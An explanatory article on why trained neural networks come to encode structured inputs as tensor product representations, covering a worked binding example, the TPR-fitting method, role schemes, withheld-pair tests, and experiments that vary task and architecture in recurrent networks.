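# Why neural networks develop symbol-like representations: architecture, task and the evidence from training

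## What are tensor product representations, and what is the question about their origin?

An artificial neural network holds information about its input as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Logicians, linguists and programmers mostly describe the same kinds of input with symbols arranged in a structure, such as words in a sentence or digits in an expression. A tensor product representation (TPR) is a method for writing a structure of symbols as a vector. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed it in the late 1980s as a way to design networks that could handle language. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) reported that TPRs closely approximate the internal vectors of many ordinary trained networks, even though nobody designed those networks to use TPRs. Nobody yet knows why training produces such vectors.

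### The binding problem

Much research on the inner workings of neural networks assumes that a network's vector for an input is the sum of smaller vectors, one for each concept in the input. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), so the vector for *dogs jump* is (2.6, 1.5). But addition ignores order. *Cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* contain the same three words, so they have the same sum, and who is chasing whom can't be recovered from it later in the network. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with *if P, then Q* and *if Q, then P*.

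Cognitive scientists know this as a form of the binding problem: how can a network of simple units record which element goes with which position? (Neuroscientists and philosophers also use the name for a broader puzzle, about how the brain joins colours, shapes and sounds into one experience. Only the narrower sense matters for TPRs.)

One way to preserve order in the sum is to give every combination of word and position its own vector, so that *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* are different concepts. Some early networks did something close to this. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English in the 1980s, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate pool of input units for each position, with one unit per letter in each pool. In 1987, Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* listed the problems with such schemes.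 They need as many units as there are elements times positions, and most of those units are inactive. They also impose a rigid limit on length and do not give similar sequences similar representations.

The first problem is much worse for language. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider having a separate concept for every word in every grammatical slot and judge that there would be far too many. Even 10,000 words and 20 slots would require 200,000 unrelated vectors, and a network could not apply what it had learned about cats as subjects to cats as objects.

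### Fillers, roles and the tensor product

A TPR also has a vector for each combination, but it builds that vector from reusable parts. The elements of a structure are its *fillers*, and the positions they occupy are its *roles*. In *cats chase dogs*, the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator. Each filler and each role has a vector. *Binding* combines a filler's vector with its role's vector so that the result records which filler is in which role.

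The operation that does the binding is the tensor product, with the symbol ⊗. One multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector and lays the products out in a grid, with a row for each number of the filler and a column for each number of the role. Adding up the grids for all the filler-role pairs gives the encoding of the whole structure:

Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here fᵢ is the vector of the i-th filler and rᵢ the vector of the role it occupies. Representing 10,000 words in 20 slots takes 10,020 vectors, rather than one for each of the 200,000 word-slot pairs.

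Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, explains why addition can be used to combine the bindings, even though it caused the trouble earlier. A structure is a conjunction of bindings: cats is the subject, *and* chase is the verb, *and* dogs is the object. The order of the parts doesn't change the meaning of a conjunction, just as it doesn't change a sum. Addition ignores order, but this does no harm because each binding contains its own position.

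The formula does not specify what the roles are. For strings of letters, the obvious roles are first, second, third and so on, but Smolensky also considers roles that consist of a letter's neighbours, such as "has *b* on its left and *a* on its right". With neighbour roles, the strings *aaa* and *aaaa* yield the same set of bindings, so no vector built from that set could distinguish them. Saying that a network uses a TPR therefore describes the form of its encoding, but not which roles it uses.

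### A worked example

Take strings of two letters, with these vectors:

- A is f_A = (1, 2) and B is f_B = (3, 1).
- The first position is r₁ = (1, 0) and the second position is r₂ = (1, 1).

A plain sum of the letter vectors gives (4, 3) for both AB and BA. For the TPR of AB, binding A to the first position gives the matrix f_A ⊗ r₁, with rows (1×1, 1×0) and (2×1, 2×0), which are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Binding B to the second position gives a matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The sum of the two matrices has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). The same steps for BA give a different matrix.

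| Step | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| Bind the first letter to r₁ | rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) | rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) |
| Bind the second letter to r₂ | rows (3, 3) and (1, 1) | rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Add the two grids | rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) | rows (4, 1) and (3, 2) |
| Multiply by (1, −1) | (1, 2), which is A | (3, 1), which is B |
| Multiply by (0, 1) | (3, 1), which is B | (1, 2), which is A |

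Both matrices have the earlier plain sum, (4, 3), as their first column, because both role vectors begin with a 1. The second column shows the order. If both positions had shared the role vector (1, 0), the two strings would have had the same matrix, with rows (4, 0) and (3, 0), and the order would have been lost again.

The last two lines of the table show *unbinding*, the linear operation that recovers the filler of a given role. Reading the first letter requires a vector u whose dot product with r₁ is 1 and with r₂ is 0 (the dot product multiplies numbers in matching positions and adds the results). The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Multiplying the matrix by it subtracts the second column from the first, which for AB leaves (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), the vector for A. The corresponding vector for the second letter is (0, 1), which picks out the second column. Neither vector depends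 on the letters in the string, so one fixed operation reads the first letter of any string. Zhang and McCoy show that, in general, multiplying Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ by the unbinding vector for role j multiplies the filler in role j by 1 and every other filler by 0.

Unbinding is exact when each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the example had a third position with the vector (2, 1), which is r₁ + r₂, then a letter C alone in that position would have the same matrix as the string CC, and no procedure could tell the two apart. Representing n independent roles requires vectors of at least n numbers, so the two-number vectors in the example allow only two. Unbinding is simpler when the role vectors are also orthogonal, meaning that their dot products with each other are zero, because a role vector of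 length 1 is then its own unbinding vector. The vectors in the example are not orthogonal, so multiplying the matrix for AB by r₁ returns (4, 3), a mixture of both letters.

In practice, failing to meet the condition does less harm than this suggests. Smolensky stressed that a TPR saturates gracefully. As roles crowd into too small a space, the fillers increasingly interfere with each other, but the scheme does not stop working at any fixed length. McCoy and colleagues likewise note that unbinding can remain highly accurate when the roles are not independent.

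### The version that applies to trained networks

No one should expect the vectors of a trained network to look like the tidy grids above. What researchers compare them with is a *linearly transformed TPR*, in which the summed grid passes through a fixed matrix W and a fixed offset b:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

McCoy and colleagues give two reasons for allowing this. The first is size. A network may use vectors of 127 numbers, and since 127 is prime, a grid with 127 cells must be a single row or column. A matrix W can turn a grid of any convenient shape into a list of the required length.

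The second reason is that two sets of vectors can have the same structure in different coordinates, much as heights in feet and heights in metres are the same quantities. As lists, the matrices of the example are (4, 3, 3, 1) for AB and (4, 1, 3, 2) for BA. If we replace the first two numbers by their sum and their difference, do the same with the last two, and then add 1 to every number, AB becomes (8, 2, 5, 3) and BA becomes (6, 4, 6, 2). The two letters are no longer recognizable in these lists, but all the information is still there, and a later layer of a network could undo the change with a single matrix and offset.

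Even with this much freedom, the claim restricts the encodings, because the same W, b, and filler and role vectors must serve for every input. Whatever their values, the encodings of AB and BA must have the same sum as the encodings of AA and BB. A network that assigned an arbitrary vector to each string would satisfy this equation only by coincidence. Longer strings give many more such equations.

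Researchers have proposed several other formulas for encoding symbols in vectors, collectively called vector symbolic architectures, and all the major ones are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR. A good match between a network's vectors and this formula therefore supports the whole family, whose members all combine fillers with roles by multiplication and then add the resulting pairs. The match concerns only the finished vectors, so the network may have computed them without ever multiplying a filler by a role.

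### From a design to something networks learn

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on neural networks (an approach then usually called connectionism) as models of the mind. They argued that thoughts have parts in particular arrangements, which is why anyone who can understand *cats chase dogs* can also understand *dogs chase cats*. In their view, if a network's representations have no such parts, nothing explains why the two abilities go together, and if they have them, the network is only hardware on which a symbol system runs.

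Smolensky wrote that the work on TPRs began as a response to this attack. The attack must have circulated before it was published, since the first paper on TPRs dates from 1987. He accepted that networks need structured representations and showed how to build them from vectors, but he rejected the conclusion that a network must process them as a conventional program would, one symbol operation after another. In *Neurocompositional computing* (2022), Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the Central Paradox of Cognition: the brain appears to compute with both continuously varying quantities and discrete structures, and these look like quite different kinds of computing.

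At this stage, designers built TPRs into networks. The 1987 paper describes how a network could learn good role vectors by reducing its error in recovering the fillers, but the designer had already wired in the multiplication of fillers and roles. Some connectionists thought analyzing representations in this way was pointless. They argued that a network with the right learning rule would learn to represent sentences without instruction, as a child does. Smolensky replied in 1990 that the learning methods of the day were too weak for this, and that if it ever became feasible, "we will still need to explain how the representation is done". He expected the explanation to require the kind of analysis he had done with TPRs.

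In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to reproduce sequences of digits. Nothing in the networks' design included tensor product representations (TPRs), yet TPRs matched the resulting vectors very well in some of the networks. They also concluded that the representations depend on both the architecture and the training task, which raises the question of what each contributes.

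### What the networks are and how they learn

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. A weight determines how strongly one unit affects another, and the weights, with some offsets, are the network's *parameters*. The *architecture*, which the designer fixes in advance, consists of the connections between units and the operations the units perform.

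Training starts from random parameters, a point called *initialisation*, and usually proceeds by *gradient descent*. The training program measures the error of the network's outputs on some examples, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to match. It repeats this many thousands of times. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the network as it was at earlier stages.

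Many networks in experiments on TPRs have two parts. The *encoder* turns an input, say the list Q M Z, into one or more vectors, and the *decoder* turns those vectors into an output, say the reversed list Z M Q. When a single vector connects the two, it must contain everything about the input that the decoder needs, so it is the natural place to look for a TPR.

A *recurrent network* reads its input one element at a time and updates a single vector of fixed size. A *transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models, keeps a separate vector for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) and passes all of them through a stack of layers. Through *attention*, the vector at each position receives a weighted sum of information from the vectors at other positions, with weights that the network computes afresh for each input. Each layer adds its output to the vector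 already at that position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. Large language models of this type usually have no separate encoder. They learn by predicting the next token of a text.

Nowhere in a standard recurrent network or transformer has the designer specified fillers, roles or a tensor product of the two.

### What the question asks

Why, then, do networks without built-in symbols come to encode structured inputs in vectors close to W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b?

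*Bottom-up pressure* is any influence on representations that comes from the architecture, whatever the network is trained to do. *Top-down pressure* is any influence that comes from what the representation is used for and reaches it through the training signal. The network that Smolensky sketched in 1987 has only bottom-up pressure. Its junctions multiply filler activity by role activity, so it produces TPRs before it has learned anything, whatever they are used for. Word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector for each word in its vocabulary, has only top-down pressure. Its architecture is a lookup table in which any word can have any vector. As McCoy and colleagues point out, any regularities in its vectors must therefore come from "top-down pressures" in training, and a word missing from the training text would not share them.

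Recurrent networks and transformers lie between these extremes. Their architecture does not require them to form a TPR, but it may make one easy to learn. Gradient descent can only find solutions that the architecture can express, and it finds some of those more readily than others. So the emergence of a TPR in training does not by itself favour the top-down explanation.

Two other possible sources of symbolic structure, the training data and the learning rule, need separate treatment. Networks that predict text learn from sentences that people wrote, and McCoy and colleagues allow that symbolic structure may emerge only when the training data came from systems that use symbols. As for the learning rule, a task usually has many solutions, and gradient descent from a random start may tend to find the orderly ones for reasons largely unrelated to the task or the architecture.

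The claim that a network has TPR structure because of its architecture, or because of its task, is a counterfactual claim about whether the structure would remain if one were changed and the other kept the same. Researchers can test this by training new networks. The equivalent question about the human mind is harder to answer because nobody can rerun development with a different brain.

The answers still need careful interpretation. Architecture and task might each be enough to produce the structure, in which case changing either one would leave it in place and neither would appear responsible. Or they might produce it only together. The answers also depend on what counts as a different architecture. A recurrent network and a transformer move information differently, but both store it in vectors and multiply those vectors by matrices, so a structure found in both might still be due to what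 they share. Changing the task might also alter the roles but keep the TPR form, so the reason a network forms a TPR at all could differ from the reason it uses particular roles.

Comparisons between finished networks also don't show how each one developed. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather rather than studying how feathers grow, and they leave the study of development to future research. Saphra (2021), in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, argues that understanding why networks model language so well requires analysing the training process, as linguists study children to learn about the human bias towards linguistic structure.

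## How can one test whether a network represents structure this way?

To test whether a network's vectors are sums of filler-role bindings, a researcher can build the closest possible TPR imitation of them and check whether the rest of the network works as well with the imitation as with the originals. Inspecting the numbers that encode the list Q M Z would not settle the question, because the matrix W may have mixed every binding into every number. McCoy and colleagues introduced this method in their 2018 paper under the name tensor product decomposition networks, and in 2026 they extended it to more kinds of network, including large language models, under the name DISCOVER (from "dissecting compositionality in vector representations").

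### Fitting a TPR to a frozen network

The running example of the 2026 paper is a recurrent network that reverses lists such as Q M Z. The lists have one to six letters, and letters may repeat. A single vector of 64 numbers connects the encoder to the decoder. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, which differed only in their random initial parameters, and all ten reversed every list in a test set of 5,000 new ones. The 64 numbers must therefore record which letters are in the list and where. To find out how they do so, the method takes four steps:

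1. Freeze the trained network and collect its encoding of each list.
2. Choose a *role scheme*, which is a hypothesis about the roles the network uses. The letters serve as the fillers.
3. Fit the formula W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b to the encodings. Gradient descent adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the mean squared difference between the formula's vectors and the network's is as small as it can make it.
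4. Compute the formula's vectors for the test lists and give them to the network's own decoder in place of the real encodings.

*Approximation accuracy* is the proportion of test lists for which the decoder then produces the entire correct output. (The 2018 paper called it substitution accuracy.) The decoder was never trained on the imitation vectors, and the fitting in step 3 does not use the decoder's outputs, so neither has been adjusted to suit the other.

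In the example, each filler and each role has a vector of 20 numbers, so each grid has 400 cells, which W reduces to 64 numbers. With 26 letters and 21 roles, the fit has about 26,600 adjustable numbers in all. The same numbers must work for all of the about 321 million possible lists. W is also necessary. When McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to a digit-reversing network in 2018, using fillers of ten numbers and roles of six, accuracy was 0.99 with the matrix and 0.0002 without it.

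Approximation accuracy measures whether the TPR captures everything the decoder uses, so it can be high even when the imitation isn't exact. Zhang and McCoy applied the same procedure to three types of recurrent network, each trained to copy or to reverse sequences of six symbols. Given the fitted vectors, the decoders produced the right output 99.97% of the time, but those vectors accounted for only about 94% of the variance in the real ones. The remaining 6% had almost no effect on the output and could be noise or information that these tasks don't need.

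A more common way to study a network's vectors is to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to predict one fact from them, such as the identity of the third letter. A probe's success shows that the fact is present, but not how the vector as a whole is organized or whether the network uses that fact. Probes can also fail where the TPR fit succeeds. In some of Zhang and McCoy's networks, linear probes could not fully recover the sequence, although the decoders made almost no errors on the fitted vectors.

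### Choosing the roles

McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes on the list-reversing networks. The table shows the roles each scheme gives to the letters of Q M Z C. Its last column comes from the 2018 paper, which reported exact averages for a similar network that reversed lists of digits.

| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M, Z, C | Number of roles (26 letters) | Accuracy, digit reversal (2018) |
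|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first, second, third, fourth | 6 | 0.062 |
| Right-to-left | fourth-to-last, third-to-last, second-to-last, last | 6 | 0.986 |
| Bidirectional | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | 21 | 0.995 |
| Wickelroles | #_M, Q_Z, M_C, Z_# | 729 | 0.177 |
| Bag-of-words | the same role for all | 1 | 0.002 |

A bidirectional role gives a letter's distance from both ends of the list, so (0,3) means "first of four". A list of length n has n such roles, so lists of one to six letters have 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 in total. Wickelroles, named after Wayne Wickelgren, are the neighbour roles that Smolensky considered in 1990. On each side of a letter is either one of 26 letters or the edge of the list (written #), which makes 27 × 27 = 729 roles. In the bag-of-words scheme every letter has the same role, so the formula records which letters are present but not their order.

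For the letter-reversing networks, the bidirectional scheme reached an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98% in all ten runs. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did badly, much as with digits. This makes sense for reversal, because the decoder must begin with the last letter, whatever the length of the list. Bag-of-words roles did badly, as expected if the encodings contain information about order.

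The failures matter as much as the success because they are evidence that the formula is not flexible enough to fit anything. Left-to-right position is a sensible way to encode a list and identifies every list uniquely, yet the formula did not fit when it used that scheme.

### Editing one part of an encoding

Approximation accuracy is measured by replacing the whole encoding at once. If the encoding is a sum of separate contributions, it should also be possible to change one and leave the others alone. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced an experiment of this type, called *constituent surgery*.

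Suppose the list-reversing network has encoded Q M Z as a vector. The researcher subtracts the fitted contribution of Z in third position, W(f_Z ⊗ r₃), from that vector and adds the contribution of U in third position, W(f_U ⊗ r₃). The offset b stays the same because it belongs to the encoding as a whole. If the analysis is right, the result should be close to the network's encoding of Q M U, and the decoder should produce U M Q. (This example uses left-to-right roles for simplicity, but the experiments on letter lists used bidirectional ones.)

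The edit changes all 64 numbers by precise amounts, because no single number encodes the third letter. It also preserves the part of the original vector that the formula didn't capture. McCoy and colleagues made 1,000 such edits in each of their single-vector letter networks, and the decoders produced the predicted output almost every time.

Soulos and colleagues used a harder task, SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. *Jump opposite left*, for instance, becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". They replaced the contribution of *opposite* with that of *around* and checked whether the decoder produced the actions for *jump around left*. They also changed several words one after another in the same vector, and accuracy stayed high even after long chains of edits. Small errors in the fitted contributions would add up over such a chain, so the result suggests that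 the individual contributions are accurate, as well as their total.

Surgery therefore gives causal evidence that the decoder responds to the separate parts of the encoding.

### What a good fit proves

The formula W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b seems to imply two properties of an encoding. *Additivity* means that the encoding is a sum of separate contributions, one for each filler-role pair. *Systematic binding* means that each contribution is also built from a filler part and a role part, which the network reuses in other pairs. A good fit establishes only additivity, as a little algebra shows.

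Since W is linear, it can act on each binding separately:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b = Σᵢ W(fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Now suppose the filler vectors are *one-hot*, so each letter has a vector of 26 numbers with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the 21 bidirectional roles also have one-hot vectors, of 21 numbers each. The grid for a pair then has 26 × 21 = 546 cells, with a single 1 in a different cell for each pair. Multiplying W by such a grid picks out one column of W. Since the columns of W can be any vectors, W is now a lookup table with an independent entry for each of the 546 pairs. The formula still looks like a TPR, but nothing connects the entry for "A, first of four" with the entry for "A, second of four".

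Any additive encoding therefore fits the formula perfectly, however disorderly its 546 contributions are. The equation from the worked example, in which the encodings of AB and BA have the same sum as those of AA and BB, also holds for any additive encoding, because each side contains A and B once in each position. It therefore can't distinguish real bindings from a lookup table. Constituent surgery can't either, because one can subtract and add the table's entries just as well.

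The problem also arises with vectors that aren't one-hot, whenever the filler vectors have at least as many numbers as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles. In the 2018 experiments both had 20 numbers, for ten digits and six right-to-left positions, so a close fit with those roles could have been a lookup table with 60 entries. One result in the same paper hints at more than a lookup table. When McCoy and colleagues reduced the filler vectors to three numbers, too few to give ten digits independent vectors, accuracy for the reversing network was still 0.82.

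Additivity means that 546 vectors and an offset are enough to describe the encodings of 321 million lists. This is not a trivial result, because a nonlinear network could easily have encoded the lists in some other way. But additivity is also compatible with the scheme that TPRs were meant to improve on, in which *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* are unrelated concepts.

The distinction matters because the two properties may have different origins. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so that architecture might readily produce sums, whatever the vectors being added. But addition does not require *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* to share a part. If they do share one, the cause might be the task or some advantage of reusing parts during learning. The two properties could also appear at different times in training, and a researcher who measured only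 approximation accuracy would see only additivity emerge.

### The withheld-pair test

If a network binds fillers to roles systematically, its encoding of one filler-role pair should be predictable from its encodings of other pairs. Suppose each pair contributes a single number to the encoding. A, B and C contribute 1, 2 and 3 in first position, and A and B contribute 10 and 20 in second position. If each contribution is the product of a filler number and a role number, C must contribute 30 in second position. If the contributions are entries in a lookup table, C could contribute any number there, whatever the other five numbers are.

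McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the TPR on data that lacked certain pairs, then measuring approximation accuracy on lists that contained them. For the letter networks, they left out every list with A in first position, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth. They also left out lists with the same letters at the matching distances from the end: A as the sixth-to-last letter, B as the fifth-to-last, and so on up to F as the last. Otherwise, a five-letter list starting with B might have revealed how the network encodes B in second position in a six-letter list, since B is fifth-to-last in both.

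The network's training included all these pairs, and only the fit excluded them. The test is therefore about how the network represents pairs it was trained on, and a pass does not imply that the network could handle a combination absent from its training.

How well could the fit do if the network had no systematic binding? Take the test list A M C D Q W, in which A, C and D are in withheld positions. McCoy and colleagues assume, generously, that the decoder would still place M, Q and W correctly and would still output the three remaining letters, but without any information about which goes where. There are 3! = 6 ways to put three letters into three slots, and one of them is right. In general, the best possible accuracy with n withheld pairs is 1/n!:

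| Withheld pairs in the list | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | about 17% |
| 4 | about 4% |

When a list has only one withheld pair, the baseline is already 1.00 because there is only one letter and one slot to match, so only lists with more than one withheld pair can provide evidence. For the list-reversing network, the fit scored 1.00 (to two decimal places) on lists with two withheld pairs, where the baseline is 0.50. The fit also clearly beat the baseline for nearly all the other letter networks once there were enough withheld pairs.

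If the filler and role vectors have more coordinates than they need, the fit can set each pair's contribution independently, which leaves the contributions of the withheld pairs at whatever values they happened to have. To discourage this, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty to the fitting error. For each of the 20 coordinates of the filler vectors, they took the length of the vector formed by all the fillers' values at that coordinate. The penalty is the sum of these lengths plus a similar sum for the roles, multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. It tends to push whole coordinates to zero, which leaves fewer numbers per filler and role and forces pairs to share them. They used the withheld pairs with B and E to choose the strength and kept those with A, C, D and F for the final test.

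The penalty had no effect for some networks but a large effect for others. In fits to three language models, it raised accuracy on lists or sentences with several unfamiliar pairs from zero to nearly 0.9.

A check on two artificial encoders suggests that the penalty does not create the systematic structure it is supposed to detect. One encoder computed a true TPR. The other was a lookup table that held an independent random vector for each filler-role pair and added up the vectors for the pairs in a list. McCoy and colleagues froze both encoders at their random initial values and trained only the decoders, which learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy in every run. They froze the lookup table because training might have made its vectors systematic, as happened with word2vec.

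When no pairs were missing, the TPR formula fitted both encoders well, as expected from the one-hot argument. When pairs were missing, it still fitted the true TPR but failed completely on the lookup table.

The test is more informative when a network passes than when it fails. A network can pass only if its encodings have some regularity from which the missing contributions can be predicted. Failure could mean that there is no such regularity, but it could also result from noise, a poor choice of roles or a badly tuned penalty.

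### Objections to the method

The experimenter chooses the roles, so when no scheme fits, it is unclear whether the network lacks TPR structure or uses roles that nobody thought of. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues found no good fit for a network that processed digits in both directions, and they could not say which explanation was right.

Soulos and colleagues instead had a second neural network learn the roles. It reads the input and assigns each word a blend of up to 50 role vectors, with a penalty that favours choosing just one. On the SCAN task, the best hand-made scheme reached an accuracy of 44%, while the learned roles reached 94.8%, or 92.4% when each word had to have exactly one role. Anyone using only hand-made schemes would have concluded that the network being tested had little TPR structure.

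The learned roles were also intelligible. One occurred only with the word *and*, and another marked the last word before *after*. The researchers wrote rules that predicted the role of every word in 98.7% of the test commands.

Learned roles also weaken the evidence because a network that computes roles from the whole input can do some of the encoding itself. The version with exactly one role per word limits this risk. McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-made roles in 2026, explaining that they wanted to know how networks represent structure and preferred tasks where the structure was fairly clear.

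**A richer scheme always fits at least as well as any simpler one it contains.** If a network uses left-to-right positions, a bidirectional TPR can match it by giving "second of four", "second of five" and "second of six" the same vector. A near-perfect bidirectional fit therefore doesn't show that the network distinguishes all 21 roles. McCoy and colleagues did not simplify the fitted TPR until it began to fail, which would be necessary to find out what the network does distinguish. They wanted to know whether any TPR fits, and an unnecessarily rich one is enough for that.

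Taken to an extreme, though, this would make the claim empty. If a role could include the identity of the entire list, each list would have its own roles and any encoding would fit. Testing on new lists rules this out, because their roles would not have been in the data used for fitting.

**The results for lists don't support the idea that schemes with more roles succeed because they have more adjustable numbers.** Wickelroles, with 729 roles, did worse than bidirectional roles, with 21, in every letter network whose task depended on order. Left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have six roles each, yet one nearly always worked for reversing digits and the other nearly always failed.

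Wickelroles are at a disadvantage because they give AABAAA and AAABAA the same set of bindings. But few lists are ambiguous in this way, and in another comparison, on lists of words without repeats, 12 bidirectional roles beat a scheme with 301 roles that identified every list uniquely. For some of the language-model results, it is harder to rule out that a scheme fitted better because it had more roles, since the best-fitting scheme usually had the most.

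**The method does not distinguish TPRs from other vector symbolic architectures.** Many of these architectures start with the same grid of products of filler and role numbers, then reduce it. One multiplies the two vectors number by number, which keeps only the diagonal. Holographic reduced representations, proposed by Tony Plate in 1991, sum the cells along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges. Both reductions are linear, so W can perform them, and an encoding of either type will pass as a linearly transformed TPR.

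The 2018 paper tested these alternatives on the digit-reversing network. With vectors of 60 numbers, number-by-number multiplication fitted as well as the tensor product, scoring 0.99 with both right-to-left and bidirectional roles. The holographic formula scored 0.96 with right-to-left roles but only 0.07 with bidirectional ones. With vectors of 20 numbers, both alternatives fitted much worse than the tensor product.

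McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because their claim is about the whole family. An explanation of why the structure emerges therefore has to account for encodings that add up contributions from filler-role pairs, and for contributions that reuse the same fillers and roles. It does not have to cover why networks would use the tensor product rather than another member of the family.

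## What happens when architecture and task are varied separately?

The most direct evidence on why TPR structure develops comes from small networks that manipulate short lists. These networks take little compute to train, so a researcher can train dozens of them, changing either the task or the architecture while keeping the other fixed, and fit TPRs to each network. McCoy and colleagues did this with recurrent networks in 2018 and with four kinds of network in 2026.

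### One architecture, four tasks

For the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues generated 50,000 random lists of one to six digits. They trained each recurrent network either to copy a list, reverse it, sort it into ascending order, or interleave it by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. Interleaving turns 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 into 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. Only the correct answers differed between the tasks. In every case, the encoder read the digits from left to right and ended with a vector of 60 numbers, from which the decoder produced the answer.

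The table shows the approximation accuracy of five role schemes, averaged over five networks for each task.

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

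Networks trained to copy and networks trained to reverse tend to count positions from opposite ends. A copying decoder needs the first digit first, and the copying networks' encodings are close to a TPR that counts positions from the left. Bidirectional roles, which count from both ends, raise the accuracy from 0.87 to 0.99, so the count is not purely from the left. McCoy and colleagues call the networks' roles "mildly bidirectional", meaning that the vector for "second of four" differs from the one for "second of five", but a TPR that merges the two loses little.

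Interleaving requires knowing a digit's position from both the left and the right. In a list of four, the fourth digit comes out second, but in a list of six it comes out last. Distance from the left or the right alone therefore doesn't determine when the decoder outputs a digit. Neither one-directional scheme gets above 0.27, while the bidirectional scheme reaches 0.99.

The answer to a sorting problem doesn't depend on the order of the input, and on this task a bag of words does nearly as well as any other scheme. It scores almost zero on the other three tasks. The architecture, lists and training procedure were the same throughout, so the task must be responsible for the difference. McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them. However, although the sorting networks' encodings are missing most of the information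 about order, they are still additive, because a bag of words is a TPR with a single role.

### Nine combinations of encoder and decoder

The encoder creates the representation and the decoder uses it, so each might shape it in its own way. McCoy and colleagues made three versions of each part and trained all nine combinations on all four tasks:

- A *one-way* encoder or decoder works through the list from left to right.
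- A *two-way* version runs one recurrent network in each direction and joins their vectors.
- A *tree-shaped* encoder merges neighbouring digits into groups, and groups into larger groups, until a single vector remains. A tree-shaped decoder splits that vector up again.

The researchers supplied the trees, using a rule that groups digits by value. In the list 3116, the rule first joins the two 1s, then adds the 6, then the 3. The trees also provide a sixth role scheme, in which a digit's role is the path to it from the top of the tree. The role of the 3 is "left", and the role of the 6 is "right, then right".

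Each cell of the next table gives the accuracy of the best-fitting of the six schemes on copying, reversing and interleaving, in that order.

| Encoder | One-way decoder | Two-way decoder | Tree-shaped decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.992, 0.995, 0.992 | 0.400, 0.406, 0.728 | 0.881, 0.413, 0.373 |
| Two-way | 0.921, 0.965, 0.965 | 0.179, 0.228, 0.600 | 0.835, 0.385, 0.395 |
| Tree-shaped | 0.865, 0.802, 0.908 | 0.569, 0.549, 0.643 | 0.958, 0.612, 0.606 |

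The results differ much more between columns than between rows. With a one-way decoder, bidirectional roles fitted best for every encoder on all three tasks and never scored below 0.80. With a tree-shaped decoder, tree positions always fitted best, but the fit was close only for copying. With a two-way decoder, no scheme fitted well.

The encoder had a smaller effect. Among copying networks with a one-way decoder, tree positions scored 0.53 when the encoder was tree-shaped, compared with 0.25 and 0.21 for the other two encoders. A tree-shaped encoder therefore puts some tree structure into the vector even when the decoder doesn't use trees.

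These results complicate the distinction between bottom-up and top-down pressure. The decoder is part of the architecture, but it comes after the representation and can influence the encoder only through the training signal. Its structure therefore affects the encoding as part of what the representation is used for, which makes the strongest architectural effect in the 2018 experiments a top-down one.

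The poor fits with two-way decoders may mean that the right roles were not tried or that the networks did not use a TPR. McCoy and colleagues also suggest that networks with a two-way encoder and decoder may never have found a reliable way to encode order. This is plausible, since those networks copied only 83% of lists correctly. It is less convincing for networks with a one-way encoder and a two-way decoder, which copied 95% of lists correctly but had a best fit of only 0.40.

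The size of the vector might also play a part. The two-way decoder compresses the 60 numbers into 30 before either half produces any output, and no one-way decoder used so few, so the experiment changed the direction of decoding and the size of the usable vector together. Whatever the cause, it affects only the encoding of order. When networks with two-way decoders learned to sort, a bag of words fitted them with an accuracy of at least 0.90.

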